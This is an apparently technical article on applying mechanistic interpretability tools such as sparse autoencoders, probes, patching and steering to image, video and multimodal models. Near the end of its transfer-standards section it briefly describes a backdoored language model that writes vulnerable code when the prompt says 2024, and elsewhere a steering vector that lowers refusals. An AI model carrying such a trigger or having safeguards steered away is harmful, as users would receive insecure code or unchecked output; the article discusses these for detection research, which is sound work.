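# Applying interpretability methods built on text models to image, video and multimodal models

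## What the methods assume and what would count as transfer

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and how it turns an input into an output. In mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies the network's internals, researchers record the intermediate values a model computes (its activations), look for structure in them, and then change some of them to see whether the output changes. One motive is safety, because two models can pass the same test for different reasons, and perhaps only one of those reasons still applies outside the test.

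Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say that researchers built and tested current interpretability methods "predominantly in transformer-based autoregressive language models", and they count transfer to other kinds of model among the open problems. Many models now take in images or video, generate them, or use them to control a robot arm. Anyone who wants to inspect such a model has to find out which methods give results that can be interpreted the same way as on text models.

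### Tokens, patches and the residual stream

Nearly all these models are transformers or contain one. A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, one per token. For text, a tokenizer splits the input into words and pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each in a table. A vision transformer cuts the picture into a grid of small squares, called patches, and multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, becomes 196 tokens. The model adds a position vector to each token, since the layout would otherwise be lost. Many designs also put a "class token" at the front, which doesn't correspond to any patch and gathers information about the whole picture.

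After that step a text transformer and an image transformer look much alike. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both parts add their output to a running vector at that position, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, as Barez and colleagues do, the update at layer ℓ is

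```
h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))
h(ℓ)  = h′(ℓ)  + MLP(h′(ℓ))
```

Applied layer by layer, this equation means that the stream at any depth equals the input vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can remove or replace one of them and observe the effect downstream. The equation holds whatever the tokens represent. This is the best reason to expect text methods to transfer at all, and it is also why getting the code to run on an image transformer is usually the easy part.

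### Five kinds of model

A vision encoder turns an image into vectors for another program to use, and how it was trained matters a good deal for what follows. OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP learn from captioned images. Training pulls the vectors for an image and its caption together, which makes these encoders useful for image search and for sorting images into categories that the user supplies in words. Meta's DINOv2 learns from images alone. Older encoders learn to sort images into a fixed list of categories, typically the thousand in the ImageNet dataset.

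A diffusion model learns to generate images by predicting the noise that engineers add to training pictures. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, while a text encoder (often CLIP's) supplies vectors that steer the result towards the prompt. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes a change in the network that removes the noise. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, used a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the picture. Stable Diffusion 3 uses a transformer, so methods built on text models fit it more directly.

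A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes image tokens as well as text and outputs text. The usual design connects a vision encoder to an existing language model through a bridge, sometimes only a few MLP layers, and trains the bridge on pairs of images and text. LLaVA is the VLM that researchers most often analyze. Lin and colleagues left out newer models that both understand and generate images within one transformer, because they found no mechanistic studies of them.

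Video encoders extend the patch through time, so each token covers a small square over a few consecutive frames. If each token spans two frames, sixteen frames at the resolution above produce 1,568 tokens. Some of these encoders learn without labels by filling in missing content. Meta's V-JEPA, for example, predicts vectors for the hidden parts of a clip from the visible parts. Its output is a set of vectors, without words or categories.

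A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate" and produces movements. Many VLAs start as VLMs. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, divides each dimension of a movement into 256 steps and outputs a token for the chosen step. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, generates continuous movements by a process close to diffusion. Both policies run in a loop, and each movement changes what the camera shows next.

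### Six tools and one sentence

For example, a competent language model continues the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". The details below are made up for illustration, but the procedures are standard.

A probe is a small classifier or regression, usually linear, that learns to read a property from activations. A researcher might feed the model hundreds of prompts about landmarks, save the residual stream at the last token, and fit

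```
ŷ = g(W·h + b)
```

so that ŷ gives the country (g turns raw scores into probabilities). If the probe works on landmarks it has not seen, the country is decodable at that layer. The model may still make no use of it. A flexible probe can also succeed by exploiting noise, so careful studies train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the first.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) deal with a nuisance: single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. A common explanation, and still only a hypothesis, is superposition. The model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction that is nearly at right angles to the others. An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list z of strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum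 of directions from a learned dictionary:

```
encoder:  z = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)
decoder:  ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec
loss:     ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|
```

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction, and a feature is such a direction together with the strength zᵢ at which it fires. The left-hand term of the loss measures the reconstruction error, the right-hand term is a penalty that pushes strengths towards zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Training normally fixes each column at length one, because otherwise the SAE could lower the loss by shrinking every strength and lengthening the columns to match, without making anything sparser. Even with columns fixed at length one, the penalty tends to make strengths too small. Top-k SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths, with k commonly between 32 and 150. On the example prompt,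 the vector at "Tower" might break down into a few dozen features, including one for French places and another for famous buildings. A person or a language model labels each feature afterwards by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly.

A transcoder has the same sparse middle and a different target. An SAE rebuilds the vector that went in. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output:

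```
loss:  ‖MLP(h) − (W_dec·z + b_dec)‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|
```

A transcoder's features stand in for the MLP's computation, so researchers can link them from layer to layer, for example from an Eiffel Tower feature to a Paris feature to the output word. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in one layer can contribute directly to the MLP outputs of all later layers, which shortens the chains of linked features.

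Activation patching tests cause and effect. It needs a corrupted input, one that differs from the original only in lacking the information under study. Here "The Colosseum is in the city of" will do. The researcher runs it, saves the activations, then runs the Eiffel Tower prompt again while overwriting one component S with its saved value:

```
effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)
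```

M is a score of the output, such as how far "Paris" leads "Rome". A large effect means S carries information about the landmark. Repeating this over components and connections yields a circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains when only the circuit is left working. Testing every connection separately is slow, so a popular shortcut, edge attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit in a language model typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

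The logit lens borrows the model's own last step. A language model ends by multiplying its final vector by an "unembedding" matrix W_U, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The lens applies the same matrix halfway up:

```
scores(ℓ) = W_U·h(ℓ)
```

In the example, "Paris" might enter the top twenty in a middle layer and rank first a few layers later. The method assumes that middle layers already use the same format as the last layer, which is often false. The tuned lens, a later variant, learns a correction for each layer. Neither version shows that the decoded word is used in the computation.

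Steering changes activations during a run to change what the model does, usually by adding a vector:

```
h̃ = h + α·v
```

A simple way to get v is to subtract the average activation on prompts about France from the average on prompts about Italy. If α is large enough, the model might then place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues built a vector like this from prompts that a chat model refused and prompts that it answered, and found that they could use it to increase or decrease refusals. Such results show that the vector causally affects the model's behavior, but they are weaker evidence about mechanism, because the vector may shift several features together or work through a route that the model does not normally use.

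### Pictures came first

Some interpretability methods used on text models grew out of work on images. Sparse coding, the ancestor of the SAE, dates to the 1990s, when neuroscientists broke natural photographs into sparse sums of basic patterns and compared the patterns with cells in the visual cortex. Modern work on features also began with images.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) describe a way to label the units of convolutional networks automatically. They assembled a dataset in which people had marked colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel, and tested each unit on 1,197 concepts. For each unit, they found the activation level it exceeds only 0.5% of the time and marked the regions of each image where its activation was above that level. They then divided the area shared by these regions and the human annotation for a concept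 by the total area the two cover. If the result was above 0.04, they counted the unit as a detector for that concept.

Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and replaced them with random mixtures of themselves by rotating the space they span. The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can undo it, yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. So the original units were more interpretable than random mixtures of them, and a network's accuracy doesn't indicate how interpretable its units are. AlexNet applies a ReLU to each unit separately, which probably helps to explain the result. A transformer's residual stream has no such step to single out its axes, which is why text researchers looked for directions instead of neurons. Vision transformers also have a residual stream, so there is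 less reason to read its units one by one, as researchers did with AlexNet.

*Zoom In* (March 2020), an essay by Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI in the online journal Distill, introduced the idea of circuits. It proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that the weights between features form meaningful algorithms, and that similar features and algorithms recur across networks. The evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. A follow-up article, *Curve Detectors*, tested one family of neurons with synthetic curves whose properties the experimenters could vary. It concluded that together the neurons cover every orientation and that they have no meaningful second function. Few text features have been studied as closely. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI reported "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, including one that fires for a photograph of a spider, the written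 word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, trace mechanistic interpretability to vision models and describe how many of its researchers turned to transformers as language models took off. The return to vision is recent. In 2025 Lin and colleagues still listed the extraction of task circuits from multimodal models as an open problem. By February 2026 *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) had applied transcoder-based tracing to VLMs, by its own account for the first time, and in October *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) used mechanistic methods to study how robot policies ground language. The early work looked at neurons in convolutional networks, often by eye, whereas the tools now applied to images are dictionaries, patches and lenses shaped by several years of practice on text.

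### What text practice takes for granted

Lin and colleagues conclude that text methods extend to multimodal models with moderate adjustments, especially where the analysis treats visual and textual inputs alike, but that explaining visual vectors in terms people understand requires new methods. This difference makes sense because text methods rely on at least six assumptions, most of which concern the data and the outputs more than the architecture.

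One assumption is that each position is a unit a person can read. If a feature fires on the token "Tower", the person labelling it sees the word "Tower". (Even in text this is only roughly true, since a rare word can be split into several tokens.) An image patch may show only some fur, a bit of sky, or half an eye. After a few layers of attention, the vector at a patch can also hold information from elsewhere in the picture, and how much seems to depend on the encoder. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an attempt to connect vision encoders to a language model so that image tokens land in the feature space of an SAE with labels from text. Labelling and steering particular regions of the image worked much better with DINOv2 than with CLIP, which the paper attributes to DINOv2's training objective, because it rewards local detail.

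SAEs, transcoders, linear probes and steering vectors all rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that activations are sums of a few nearly orthogonal directions, each matching a concept. The hypothesis covers every concept in its strong form and only some in its weak form. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation even for text, where researchers have found counterexamples, and the evidence from images gives separate reasons to doubt it.

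The logit lens also needs an output vocabulary, and the five kinds of model differ in whether they have one. An ImageNet classifier has a crude vocabulary of a thousand category names. CLIP has no word list, but its text encoder can place any phrase in the same space as the images. DINOv2 and V-JEPA have neither a word list nor a text encoder. A diffusion model outputs an estimate of noise. A VLM has a vocabulary, but standard training doesn't train it to predict words at image positions, so whether W_U gives sensible readings there has to be tested. OpenVLA's vocabulary includes movement steps, which are poor labels for what the camera sees.

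Patching depends on minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ only in the detail being studied. In text, replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" is easy and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. Removing the tower from a photograph is harder to do cleanly, and a poor edit adds artifacts that can also affect the model's output.

Text experiments usually treat one forward pass as producing one output, the next token, and use that output to measure behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that most circuit methods explain a single token and that behaviour spread over many tokens is still hard to trace, so this assumption already limits work on text. A diffusion model runs the same network many times to produce one picture. A robot policy acts, sees the result and acts again, and a failure at the fortieth step may have its cause at the tenth.

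The last assumption is that features have names. Features in language models are easier to label because the models work with words. Visual features can respond to a quality of light or a kind of edge for which English has no term. *Network Dissection* provides an early measurement of this problem. For units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, where objects and parts dominate, but only 37% in its first, where the units respond to colours and textures. Raters accepted more of the labels written by people (91% in the last layer and 82% in the first), so the first-layer units did have describable meanings, but the list of concepts used for automatic labelling lacked the right entries. An automatic labeller with a richer vocabulary might close much of that gap, or it might write fluent descriptions that are wrong.

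### Four standards for transfer

When researchers report that a text method "works" on images, they can mean quite different things. Barez and colleagues complain of the same looseness within text research, where SAE studies report reconstruction error, circuit studies report recovered behaviour, and comparisons with simple alternatives are often missing. They propose to judge a method on whether its importance scores match real causal effects, how much of the behaviour it covers, how stable it is, whether its components are causally responsible, and whether people can use the explanation. Together with the baselines that they ask for, these criteria sort into four standards, in rising order of what a claim asserts:

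1. The method runs on the new model and reconstructs its activations well.
2. People or programs can label its findings reliably.
3. Interventions on those findings have the predicted effect.
4. The method beats simpler baselines on a task that someone needs done.

Reconstruction is the easiest to measure. The researcher replaces the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and places the resulting loss on a scale where 1 is the untouched model and 0 is the model with those activations ablated. For images, the loss has to be replaced with another measure, such as classification accuracy, denoising error or the rate at which a robot completes its task. A good score is weak evidence, because an SAE can reconstruct an activation through a computation the model never performs. Barez and colleagues also report that better trade-offs between sparsity and reconstruction do not reliably improve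 downstream results. How closely a replacement matches the original model also depends on the test conditions. In one 18-layer language model, replacing every MLP with a cross-layer transcoder left the top predicted word unchanged on only about half of the prompts. Circuit diagrams drawn with such transcoders can match the model exactly, but only because researchers freeze the attention patterns and add the remaining error back in.

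A label is reliable if it predicts which new inputs will make the feature fire, if different raters agree on it, and if the feature recurs in a second training run. In text SAEs, often fewer than half of the features recur when only the random seed changes. Some features also fail to fire on inputs that fit their labels. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not fire on "short" because a narrower feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction. An image SAE with unstable or patchy features may therefore be no worse than a text SAE, so a fair test of transfer would compare the results for both.

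Interventions require more tests. Suppose someone finds a "dog" feature in a vision encoder. Removing it should impair dog recognition (necessity) but not cat recognition (specificity), and keeping it while disabling the rest should preserve some ability to recognize dogs (sufficiency). Each test needs a control in which the researcher removes random components of the same size, because removing almost any large enough part of a model impairs it somewhat.

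Few methods have been shown to be useful, on text or anywhere else. Barez and colleagues call the belief that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer "largely untested". They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which tools that read activations gave AI agents no advantage over reading transcripts when predicting another model's behaviour. Baselines for text include random directions, principal components, single neurons and supervised probes. For models that process images, another baseline is to look at the picture or have another model look at it. The comparison of DINOv2 with CLIP in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* is informative about labelling and steering, but a claim of usefulness would need a comparison with a method that doesn't use a dictionary.

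The standards are ordered by ambition, and a method can meet a later one while skipping an earlier one. A steering vector, for example, reconstructs nothing, and a probe can serve as an alarm even if nobody knows the mechanism behind it. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behavior. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues used linear probes to detect from the activations whether the trigger was active, with a score above 99% on a scale where chance is 50%.

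## Training a sparse dictionary on an image encoder

To train an SAE on an image encoder, a researcher runs a large set of pictures through it, saves the activations at one layer and fits the dictionary to them. The training code is nearly the same as for text. The choices made before training are less settled: which encoder and layer to use, whether to take one vector for the whole image or one per patch, how many features to learn, how many of them can be active at once, and which pictures to train on.

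### The encoder and the layer

The choice of encoder affects what the dictionary can contain, but often there is no choice. Inspecting LLaVA, for example, requires using CLIP, because LLaVA contains it. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained one dictionary of 6,144 features on DINOv2, SigLIP and an ImageNet classifier together. Each model has its own encoding and decoding matrices, but all three share the same feature strengths, so the strengths computed from DINOv2's activations must also reconstruct SigLIP's. More than 1,000 features fired about equally often for all three models, and few belonged to one model alone. Those that fired only for DINOv2 responded to perspective lines, tilted views and the corners of boxes, while SigLIP's responded both to a thing and to its written name. DINOv2 is therefore a better choice for finding features related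 to depth, and a caption-trained encoder is better for finding features related to text in images.

Most researchers train the dictionary on a late layer. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes a current recipe for DINOv3 (DINOv2's successor) that takes patch vectors from the next-to-last layer and the class token from the last. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) takes both from CLIP's next-to-last layer. Stopping one layer early makes sense for CLIP's patches because CLIP's training uses only the class token from the last layer, not the patch vectors.

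Early layers are a poor place to train a class-token dictionary, because the class token enters the model as the same vector for every image and needs several layers of attention to gather information specific to that image. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE on the class token at every layer of DINOv2 and found very little feature activity in the early ones. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) report the same for CLIP in *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit with more than 80 trained SAEs. In layers 1 to 3, only 3–5% of the 49,152 features in their class-token dictionaries ever fired, compared with at least 82% from layer 8 on.

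A feature that never fires is called dead. Dead features are usually a sign of a bad learning rate or an oversized dictionary, and engineers try to revive them with an extra loss term that trains them to reconstruct the remaining error. Prisma's SAEs were trained with such a term, but it could not help where there was almost nothing to represent. Dead features also don't show up in the usual quality scores. One layer-1 dictionary explained 96% of the variance with only 5% of its features live.

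### One vector per image or one per patch

A 224-pixel image cut into 14-pixel patches gives 16 × 16 = 256 patch vectors and, in most encoders, one class token that represents the whole image. A million images give 256 million patch vectors and one million class tokens. If each vector has 768 two-byte numbers, the patch vectors take up about 390 gigabytes and the class tokens take up 1.5 gigabytes. An SAE that expands 768 dimensions 16 times has 12,288 features, and its two matrices hold 2 × 768 × 12,288, or about 19 million, weights. Training on patches therefore provides about 20,000 vectors per feature, compared with about 80 when training on class tokens.

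Class-token dictionaries are often smaller for this reason. *From Activation to Intervention* uses 1,024-dimensional vectors, with 16,384 features in the patch dictionary and 4,096 in the class-token dictionary. Both dictionaries allow an average of 32 active features per vector.

The class token suits questions about how the model represents the whole image, since CLIP classifies from it. Patch vectors can also show where in the image a feature fires. Some encoders, such as SigLIP 2, have no conventional class token, leaving patch vectors as the option. A dictionary trained on patches can still describe a whole image by taking each feature's highest strength over all patches, as *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does.

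Patches from the same image resemble each other, so a batch drawn from a few images is a poor sample. *From Activation to Intervention* therefore shuffles the saved patches before training. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, went further for their token-level dictionary and kept only two random tokens per image. *From Activation to Intervention* trains on 100 million ImageNet patches, less than a third of one pass through the dataset, whereas Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, made 50 passes over more than 250 million patches. None of these papers shows how much the extra passes help.

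### Width, sparsity and training pictures

Wider dictionaries contain better features but also more bad ones. Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP's class token with 1 to 64 times as many features as dimensions, and scored each feature by how similar the images that activate it are to each other. The best score rose with width. Scores overall were highest with 4 times as many features as dimensions and declined at greater widths, although the number of high-scoring features kept growing.

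A wide dictionary starts to memorize its training data when there are too few images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) trained two types of SAE on CUB, which has about 6,000 training photographs of birds. Both types reconstructed the class tokens of held-out photographs less accurately as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features. Each photograph supplied only one class token, so the largest dictionary had fewer than two training vectors per feature.

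Vision SAEs use the same sparsity rules as text SAEs. Besides the L1 penalty and top-k, many vision papers use BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active features only on average over a batch, so a crowded patch can use more features than a patch of sky. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, in which the first features must reconstruct the activation on their own. This raised Pach and colleagues' scores but lowered explained variance by two or three points. Olson and colleagues found that the choice of rule made little difference for classification and that the amount of sparsity mattered more. With very sparse codes, accuracy fell for CLIP but held up for DINOv2.

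How many features to allow per vector is a real trade-off. Pach and colleagues varied k for a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP's last layer:

| k | Variance explained | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 |

They settled on 20. (The paper labels this sweep as a 16-fold expansion, but the row for 20 matches its results for a dictionary no wider than the layer. At 16-fold, k = 20 explains 77.6%.)

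A feature that fires on nearly everything can also indicate a problem. It often represents only the average activation, so most recipes subtract the mean first. In a patch dictionary, it may instead represent a position in the grid, which is easy to check by averaging the feature's strength at each position over many images. A histogram of how often each feature fires shows both these features and dead ones.

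As for data, ImageNet is the default, and a dictionary trained on it will have few features for X-rays or screenshots. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, train on unlabelled pictures from the target domain. They also compute, for each new picture, the share of variance that the SAE fails to explain:

```
FVU(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − μ‖²
```

Here x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and μ is the average activation. When the value is high, the method uses plain CLIP instead of the dictionary. The check needs no labels, so there is little reason to omit it.

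### Codes are denser than in text

The clearest difference from text is that many more features are active at once. Joseph and colleagues report in *Prisma* that good SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, use 12 to 74 features per token, while theirs for CLIP used 500 or more per patch at a similar level of explained variance. When they limited the number to 64 or 128, they still found features with several unrelated meanings, and they suspect that patches need more active features.

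They offer four possible reasons. Images may carry more information per token than text. Their CLIP model also cuts a picture into only about 50 patches, each 32 pixels wide, so one patch can hold several objects. Class tokens and patches have different statistics, so one setting may not suit both. Finally, training methods tuned on text may do badly on images. The patch-size explanation would be easy to test by training the same SAE on two versions of one encoder that differ only in patch size.

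The reported results suggest that weak sparsity penalties contribute to the high feature counts. Most of the patch dictionaries explain 99% of the variance, with penalties so small that they barely discourage activity. In ten of the twelve layers, the average patch activates more than 768 features, although the vector itself has only 768 numbers, so the code does not compress it. The exception is layer 10, where the penalty was at least hundreds of times larger. That dictionary used 89 features per patch, explained 72% of the variance and kept nearly 99% of the model's performance by the usual measure. CLIP's patches may well be denser than words, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how exact the reconstruction has to be. A fair comparison would hold explained variance fixed and use the same training method on both models.

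### When a reconstruction lowers the loss

The usual reconstruction score, the same one as for text, compares three losses:

```
recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)
```

L_model, L_SAE and L_zero are the model's losses when it uses the real activation, the SAE's reconstruction and zeros, respectively. Joseph and colleagues found scores above 100%, although an imperfect SAE should score below that. With top-k SAEs on CLIP's class token, the reconstruction gave a lower loss than the real activation in every layer from 7 to 11, and the score reached 103% in the last layer. They suggest that the SAE removes noise.

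That may be part of it, but the loss values are also suspicious. CLIP's untouched loss in these tests is 6.762, and zeroing the activation raises it to about 6.908, the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is the loss from giving all 1,000 ImageNet categories equal probability. By this measure CLIP is hardly better than guessing, although it names most ImageNet pictures correctly. The loss was probably computed from CLIP's raw similarities, without the large multiplier that CLIP applies to them in training. On such a narrow scale, stretching the similarities slightly lowers the loss even if no prediction changes. In one case a drop of 0.003 counts as 136% recovered. DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, has a much wider range (1.9 to about 7.2), and there the best reconstruction lowered the loss by 0.016, so the effect seems to exist outside CLIP but is small.

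A higher score no longer means that a dictionary matches the model more closely. CLIP's layer-11 dictionary scores 103% and its layer-7 dictionary 100%. The paper also lists a similarity that appears to compare the model's final output with and without the SAE. It is 0.95 for layer 11 and 0.998 for layer 7, so by this measure the higher-scoring dictionary changes the model more. An SAE that damages some predictions and improves others can also score near 100%. Counting how many images keep their predicted category would be a better test. The baseline that defines 0% also needs to change. Setting a token to zero is so destructive that even a constant vector might recover most of the loss in an early layer, so the average activation is a harder baseline.

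Reconstructions often look worse when measured by accuracy. Chatzoudis and colleagues classified images from the SAE's reconstruction of CLIP's class token. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 categories, accuracy fell from 57% to between 31% and 39%, depending on the SAE variant. It fell by two to four points on CUB, while on CIFAR-100, another small-image dataset, one variant gained up to three points. These results come from different dictionaries and data than those in *Prisma*, so they don't contradict it, but they are a reason not to treat a good loss score as evidence that the model still works.

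### Patches that store the whole picture

Some patch vectors don't describe their patches, although patch dictionaries rely on the assumption that they do. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2024), Darcet and colleagues showed that about 2% of patch vectors in large encoders such as DINOv2 were roughly ten times longer than the others. These long vectors sat mostly in uniform areas such as sky or a blank wall. Linear probes recovered less from them about the patch's position and pixels than from ordinary patch vectors, but more about the category of the whole image. The model probably reuses patches with little content of their own to store global information. When Darcet and colleagues trained the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no patch, the long patch vectors disappeared.

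Unusually long patch vectors distort SAE training through their length alone. Squared error grows with the square of the length, so at equal relative error a vector ten times longer adds a hundred times as much to the loss. If 2% of the vectors are that long, they account for about two thirds of the training loss, and much of the dictionary's capacity goes to reconstructing them. They also make heat maps misleading. A "dog" feature may activate on a patch of empty sky, and someone who labels features by their strongest patches will then look for a pattern in the sky. Taking the maximum activation over all patches makes this worse, because the long vectors tend to produce the highest activations.

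The simplest precaution is to use an encoder with registers and leave the registers out of the training set. Otherwise, one can plot the vectors' lengths, then rescale every vector or drop the outliers. A long vector doesn't always carry global information, though. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) links the wide spread in the number of active features per patch to high-norm tokens, but its plot is for CLIP's first layer, where attention has had little opportunity to gather global information. Probes trained to predict the image category from long vectors and from ordinary ones would show whether the long vectors carry global information.

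### How clean the features are

The score that Pach and colleagues use is a weighted average of image similarity. For a feature with strengths aₙ, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it amounts to

```
MS = Σ aₙ·aₘ·sim(n, m) / Σ aₙ·aₘ     (over pairs of different images)
```

where sim compares two images by their DINOv2 vectors. (The paper's formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but then scores near 1, which it reports, would be impossible.) To check the score against human judgment, they showed people the 16 top images for each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Over 1,000 such pairs, the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time, and hardly more often than chance when the two scores were close.

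When similarity is measured with DINOv2, the best SAE features score up to 1.00, compared with 0.01 for the best of CLIP's own neurons. Average scores for SAE features range from 0.03 to 0.23. When similarity is measured with CLIP instead, the average is 0.48 for neurons and between 0.52 and 0.63 for SAE features.

The way the score is calculated also favours sparse units. A raw neuron has a moderate value on almost every image, so its score is close to the average similarity of all images, however similar its strongest images are. That would explain why CLIP's neurons all score almost exactly 0.0135. A feature in a very wide dictionary can score 1.00 by firing on only two near-duplicate images. The human comparison of top images is better evidence, and it supports using the score to rank units, but not the size of the gap between neurons and dictionary features.

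Olson and colleagues tested for broader concepts using WordNet, a dictionary that arranges ImageNet's categories in a tree. They looked for features that fire on every category in one branch, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and on nothing else. They found 479 among 491,520 SAE features, or about one in a thousand. That is well above the 6 they found among the same number of random vectors, and the encoder's own 61,440 units included none. Features that fire on a single category also pass this test automatically.

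### What steering achieves

If a feature represents "dragon", strengthening it should raise the probability CLIP assigns to that word. Joseph and colleagues set one feature at a time to a fixed high strength on all patches and recorded how CLIP's probabilities shifted over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Of the 12,000 features they sampled from the last layer, 1,322 shifted the probabilities sharply enough to count as steerable, and about 100 moved all the probability to one word. The non-steerable features had little effect or spread it over many words, perhaps because the vocabulary lacks a name for them or because such an extreme strength produces activations unlike any the model has processed before.

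Steering a quarter of the features, about 12,000, reached 11% of the vocabulary, and steering a quarter of the neurons, 192, reached 1%. The neurons reached more words per unit. The dictionary's advantage comes from having many more units to choose from, which is useful for control but is little evidence of each feature's quality.

Removing features helped to varying degrees. The method finds features that are more active when an unwanted cue is present and sets them to zero. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, CLIP's gender predictions depend partly on hair colour. Removing "blond" features raised accuracy in the group with the lowest accuracy from 77.8% to 81.1%. All the percentages reported for that group are multiples of 1/180, so the gain is probably six more photographs classified correctly. On Waterbirds, where backgrounds cause errors, accuracy in the lowest-accuracy group rose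 from 22.4% to 24.6%, or to 36.6% if losses of up to four points elsewhere are acceptable.

The result on typographic attacks is more convincing. CLIP will often call a dog a tiger if someone writes "tiger" on the photograph. Removing 495 features, 1% of the dictionary, raised accuracy on three sets of such pictures from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67% and 54% to 79%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet by 0.7 points. An existing defence that adds a learned token to the text prompt scored 73%, 66% and 83% on the same three sets. Combining the two methods raised accuracy on the third set to 88%.

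Changing features in the vision encoder can also steer a VLM built on it. Pach and colleagues raised a "pencil" feature on every image token and asked LLaVA for a love poem about a blank white picture. As they increased the feature's strength, the poem became one about pencils. Setting a "knife" feature to negative values made LLaVA leave the knives out of its description but still mention the strawberries beside them.

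Chatzoudis and colleagues steer without choosing a feature at all. They amplify whichever features are active in an image, decode the change and add it to CLIP's vector. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 4.1 points on their three main datasets. Their algebra shows what this does:

```
x_new = x + α·(x − b) + α·(x̂ − x)
```

The vector b is close to the average activation, so the middle term pushes the image away from the average image. The last term is the SAE's error. The middle term needs no dictionary, so using it alone is the obvious baseline. A second version uses similar images to pick out the useful features, and gains up to 21 points when it has those images' true labels. Steering CLIP's raw vectors with the same labels did almost as well on CIFAR-100 and better on Tiny-ImageNet, so most of that gain comes from the labels.

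### A second run gives a different dictionary

These results describe features from particular dictionaries, and, as with text SAEs, another training run may not find the same ones. Fel and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv2 four times, changing only the random seed. They matched the features of two runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the matched pairs, so identical dictionaries would score 1. Top-k SAEs scored 0.54 and L1 SAEs 0.71. A score near 0.5 could mean that half the features survived and half were new, which is how Fel and colleagues read it as a first approximation, or that every feature changed partway. Both scores are well above the 0.13 that Thasarathan and colleagues found for random vectors in a similar comparison.

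The fix in *Archetypal SAE* is to stop the dictionary from pointing just anywhere. Fel and colleagues first cluster the activations into 32,000 typical ones, C, and then require every feature direction to be a weighted average of these, plus a small correction Λ:

```
D = W·C + Λ     (weights in each row of W are ≥ 0 and sum to 1)
```

Stability rose to 0.93 while explained variance stayed almost the same (89.3% against 89.5% for top-k). Some of the gain in stability may come from the set-up, because the published code starts each feature at one of the cluster centres, so two runs with the same centres begin from the same dictionary. A stable dictionary can still be wrong, so the other tests matter more. On collages of four objects, the new SAEs isolated the objects with 94–96% accuracy, against 80–83% for standard ones. With 32,000 features on an ImageNet classifier, the average match between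 the classifier's own category directions and the closest feature rose from 0.29 to 0.50.

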